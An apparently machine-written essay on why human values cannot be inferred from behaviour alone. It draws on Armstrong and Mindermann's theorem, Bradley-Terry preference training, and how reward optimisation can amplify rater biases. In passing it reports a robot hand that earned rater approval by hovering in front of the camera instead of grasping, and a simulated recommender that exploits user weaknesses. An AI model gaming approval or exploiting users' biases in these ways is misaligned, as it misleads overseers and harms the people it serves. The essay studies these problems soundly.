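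The content claim has already failed for the robots and Atari games, so some versions of it can be refuted. A hidden human model also doesn't explain why random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score, or why some reward models improved after training on web pages about mathematics. Anyone who attributes a success to a human model first has to rule out general knowledge and improved confidence as explanations.

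### Why behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

The error claim is harder to assess, because people can agree about everything a rater did and still disagree about whether the rater erred. Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers that differ only in length, and picks the longer one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the longer answer then scores 1 point higher. We can't tell from the choices how much of that point comes from the value the rater places on length and how much comes from a bias, such as a habit of mistaking length for effort.

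| Value of the extra length | Bias towards length | Rater picks the longer answer | Better answer by the rater's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | The longer one |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | Neither |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | The shorter one |

A million more comparisons would measure the sum more precisely and still not show which row is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. Together they produce the person's policy:

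π = p(R).

The theorem assumes that an observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. The paper adds that whatever an AI system does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible, and the person's behaviour can't rule out that function.

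The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then describe three absurd accounts of a person:

- The person values nothing and simply follows π.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes, and always succeeds.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

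Each absurd account needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. Any correct account must also generate π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The absurd accounts are therefore among the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an account people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture. It's open to doubt because a reasonable account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. A similar construction is possible in physics, where one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, but few people conclude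 from this that simplicity is useless there.

Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If you start with the correct account of a person, reverse all the values, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. In the example, a rater who likes length and chooses sensibly becomes one who dislikes length and chooses against their own preferences. Favouring the simpler account therefore isn't a reliable way to find the correct one, and a system that acted on the wrong one would give the rater the opposite of what they want.

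Choosing between such accounts requires *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Ordinary preference training already contains one, because the Bradley-Terry rule treats every consistent tendency as a value and only random variation as error. This assumption leads to the account in the first row of the table.

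### What experiments on people can add

Experiments don't resolve this ambiguity, because they only provide more facts about behaviour, and the observer in the theorem already had all of those. Suppose the rater gets ten minutes per comparison instead of one, and now picks the longer answer only half the time. If careful judgement reveals what people value, the rater doesn't care about length and was biased when hurried. If first impressions reveal what people value and long deliberation leads them away from it, the rater does care about length.

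Economists face a related problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone identify only differences between the values of options, and that experiments in changed environments might identify more. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this for people who choose optimally. But when people make unknown kinds of mistakes, each new environment might also bring new mistakes.

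*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what an experiment can achieve once we assume a particular bias. A simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and an observer sees only the choices. If an option succeeds half the time and the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, the user perceives a 70% success rate. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user chooses exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. Programs trained to tell the two apart did no better than guessing.

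Biechy and colleagues then considered confirmation bias, in which the user is more likely to overlook a failure the more they expected success. The observer can test for this by making an option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it when an unbiased one would give up. In simulations, 16 forced failures distinguished the two about 95% of the time. The test depends on the observer knowing which bias to look for, and it can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure. They also note that a real person's choices may reflect habit, attitudes to risk or changing goals, and that most people would leave after 16 failures in a row.

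### Whether pretraining text supplies the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, because they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples, such as the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry and not enjoying it. Other examples are that moral values matter more than tastes and that people would want to lose their unconscious prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too long to write by hand. But human text is full of such judgements, so a language model could have learned most of these assumptions in pretraining.

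*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models acquire people's implicit values by learning to imitate their arguments. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible may explore new molecular techniques, but it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material. The paper also says that these models don't separate knowledge from values. A model can therefore pick up people's values along with their habits and mistakes, without distinguishing between them.

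Pretraining gives it no particular reason to sort them, because next-token training rewards accurate prediction and all three rows of the table predict the rater equally well. Armstrong makes a related point in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them rather than to predict what they will do.

People's written statements of their values don't solve the problem, because writing "I wish I read shorter things" is also behaviour. It could reflect a value, an attempt to seem busy or a passing mood. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible situations produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. More records of the same kind don't help. Reliable declarations of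 preference would help, but someone would have to decide which declarations are reliable.

This is difficult in practice as well as in theory. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order changed how people described their own values, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Gorman and Armstrong report that Netflix found that what people watched was more useful for its business than the ratings they gave. But behaviour can mislead too. They cite another study in which users sometimes clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted.

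Still, pretraining could greatly reduce what designers have to supply. They might tell a model to count a choice as a mistake if the rater would call it one after hearing the reason for it explained. The model could then use what it learned about people in pretraining to predict that many raters would say they had assumed the longer answer was more thorough. A commenter on the essay *What Even Is This Timeline* similarly defends written descriptions of an AI system's character by arguing that a document of thirty-odd pages can refer to human values in some detail, while most of the content of those values is in the training data.

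That sentence is still a normative assumption, and a reasonable person could reject it, because a persuasive explanation can also lead people to abandon good judgements. A model may learn in pretraining which assumptions people make, but training still has to be based on one of them.

### When matching the ratings is enough

A defender of preference training can reply that this doesn't matter if the aim is to produce what raters choose, because that requires only the sum of value and bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that RLHF can produce useful policies even though comparisons only partly identify the reward.

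This is a good reply for a system that only predicts or imitates raters, but a policy trained to maximise the reward can choose the preferred answer more often than the rater does. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, and the longer one scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the fully optimised policy writes the longer answer 73% of the time, just as often as the rater picks it. With β at 0.1, it does so 99.995% of the time. This is an improvement if the rater values length, but if the rater was biased, training has made the rater's mistake nearly universal.

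Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a simulated video service. Each day it recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user who has both preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. They compared two systems that both knew everything about the user:

| What the system selects | User watches to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The video the user is most likely to finish | About 77% of the time | −2.4 |
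| The video that best fits the user's preferences | About 46% of the time | +3 |

A benefit of zero means that the user would have been equally well off doing something else. The systems had the same human model and differed only in how they used it. The researchers could calculate the benefit because they had decided which of the user's traits were preferences and which were weaknesses, which they could not have inferred from behaviour alone.

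The counterexample therefore does not refute the error claim, because it counts approval as success, and raters also approved of the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. But the error claim is too strong for other reasons. The theorem implies that someone has to assume what counts as a mistake, but not that designers need a theory of cognition. For the robot hand, adding a few white lines to the video was enough to fix the problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) replaces a theory of error with labelled examples. It trains a network on behaviour for which the reward is already known, so whoever provides the labels also provides the normative assumption.

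### Checking that training worked

To find out whether training worked, designers need a standard other than the approval they trained on, but that standard often has nothing to do with psychology. The 2017 team compared its policies with the hidden game scores, and a simulator's record would have shown that the robot hand had grasped nothing. So the claim that designers need a theory of human cognition to check whether training worked is false as a general rule.

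The claim that a theory of human cognition is needed is much more plausible for advice, comfort and persuasion, where people can be satisfied with an answer that was bad for them. The theory of polite speech was useful here because it separated concern for the listener from a wish to seem kind. Showing that preference training produces answers raters like can't refute this narrower claim, because the dispute is about whether raters' approval is enough to make an answer good.

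In *What Even Is This Timeline*, Davis (2026) takes the more ambitious view that a serious alignment agenda would rest on a deep mechanistic understanding of intelligence and human values. Its practitioners would know what every part of the brain does and could write code that does the same. Davis concedes that this is impossibly ambitious, and that developers now rely instead on what models learned about people and morality in pretraining. Davis finds some hope in how well this has gone, but warns that success so far doesn't prove the approach correct and that the next model might be dangerous.

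In the discussion that followed, one participant replied that the theory Davis wants may not exist. On this view, a network that predicts human text has to be enormous because human behaviour consists of countless special cases, and no short account of the brain exists. Another participant answered that this wouldn't be reassuring, because a theory could be both necessary for safety and impossible to obtain. That seems right. If the theory can't be obtained, there is little point in waiting for it, but this doesn't make the available checks any better.

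Armstrong and Mindermann give a better argument for wanting to know about mechanisms. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two opposite motives. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger one.

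Reading Alice's program could settle the question. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. A mechanistic account of the brain might similarly answer questions that choices leave open, however many comparisons are collected. But reading the program helps only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance, and the variables in a brain have no labels.
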